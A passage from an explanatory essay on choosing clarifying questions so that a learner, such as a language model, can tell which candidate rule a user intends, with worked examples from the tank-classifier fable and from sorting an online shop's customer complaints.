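Most people can probably judge a string like 9:30 well within that time, but not a photograph of a crowd. Prasad and colleagues didn't report times, so anyone building such a tool would have to measure them. Ten or twenty trial questions of each kind would give a reasonable estimate of the times but a rather poor one of the accuracy.

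### A procedure for choosing the question

These results suggest the following procedure. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the order of the steps is a judgment.

1. **Find out whether the person can state the rule.** If they can, use their statement to generate candidates, but don't treat it as final, since a word like "clustering" may have several meanings. If they can only recognize cases, go straight to cases.
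2. **Look for a short case on which the candidates disagree.** If the person can judge it in a few seconds without looking anything up, ask for a label. Choose a clear case over a borderline one.
3. **If the cases are large, describe the relevant difference in words and offer a few possible results.** This suits tables, nested data and crowded photographs. It also works when the learner has no suitable case to show.
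4. **Show the rule itself only if people can judge its parts separately.** A word and the label it indicates are easy to judge. A formula usually isn't, because its parts interact. Show an example of what each part does.
5. **Match the method to the number of candidates.** About four can fit into one multiple-choice question. With more, labels are usually better. If nobody can list the candidates, as with a codebook for 30 labels, ask for a reason with each disputed label and have a language model write new rules from the reasons.
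6. **Keep checking for as long as a wrong rule would cost more than the checks.**

Checking a rule before using it is worthwhile if the check saves more time on average than it takes. Suppose a rule will sort 20,000 messages, and a wrong rule would misfile 5% of them, or 1,000. If each mistake takes a minute to fix and the chosen rule has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 100 minutes. A check that catches a wrong rule 80% of the time would save 80 minutes on average, so it is worth doing if it takes less than 80 minutes.

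A single mistake in a rule that controls access to medical records may do far more harm than losing a day to checking, so it makes sense to test the winning rule with a second kind of question.

Some rules have no pattern that examples could reveal. Prasad and colleagues point out that a person would have to list every country to specify "countries of North America" by examples alone. Letting the person state the category and then asking only about doubtful members is better in such cases.

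### The tank classifier

The user in the tank fable can easily state the rule "find tanks", but the learner's candidates are two heads of a neural network, which nobody can read. The cases are photographs that a person can judge in a second or two, so the learner should show a tank under cloud and an empty field in sunshine, and ask whether to flag each one.

| Tank under cloud | Empty field in sunshine | What the answers suggest |
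|---|---|---|
| yes | no | The user means tanks |
| no | yes | The user means sunny pictures |
| no | no | Perhaps only tanks in sunshine count |
| yes | yes | Perhaps either a tank or sunshine is enough |

The last two rows fit neither head, so those answers would show that the user made a mistake or that the right rule is missing.

If the collection has no photographs of tanks under cloudy skies, the learner could generate one or ask the user in words, "Should I flag a tank if the sky is cloudy?" A verbal answer shows what the user wants, but not whether either head behaves that way. The head that looks like a tank detector may respond to straight edges or green paint, so someone still has to check it on real photographs.

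A mistake here could do serious harm, so the learner shouldn't stop after two labels. The user should look for cases that the chosen head gets wrong, such as tanks in snow, at dusk or under camouflage nets, and trucks with a similar outline. The final check should use photographs from the place where the army will use the classifier, not from the old collection.

### Sorting customer messages

Suppose the manager of an online shop wants a language model to pick out complaints. The manager recognizes a complaint on sight but has never defined one. The model suggests three rules: the message reports a mistake by the shop, it expresses anger, or it asks for a refund or replacement.

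All three are easy to read, and all three sound reasonable, so the manager may well approve whichever comes first. Short messages that separate them are more useful:

| Message | Reports a mistake | Expresses anger | Asks for a refund or replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The parcel came a day late, but no harm done." | yes | no | no |
| "Worst shop I have ever used." | no | yes | no |
| "I ordered the wrong size. Can I get a refund?" | no | no | yes |

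There are eight ways to label these messages, and only three match a candidate rule. If the manager counts the late parcel and the angry message as complaints, but not the wrong size, no candidate fits. If the manager then gives the reason "I want to know whenever we may have let someone down", the model can propose a new rule that covers both mistakes and anger.

The learner can then use the method that worked in the tutoring project, in which several language models apply the new rule to a few thousand messages. The manager labels about 20 messages on which the models' labels differ and explains each choice in a sentence. This would take about an hour at the tutoring experts' pace, though short messages should go faster.

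When the model rewrites the rule, the tool should show the manager some messages whose labels changed and ask whether each change is right, rather than only asking for approval of the new wording. Asking about single words would be quick but less reliable, since "refund" also appears in "Thanks for the quick refund".

The manager should also look for missed complaints, for example by searching the unflagged messages for words such as "disappointed" or "still waiting".
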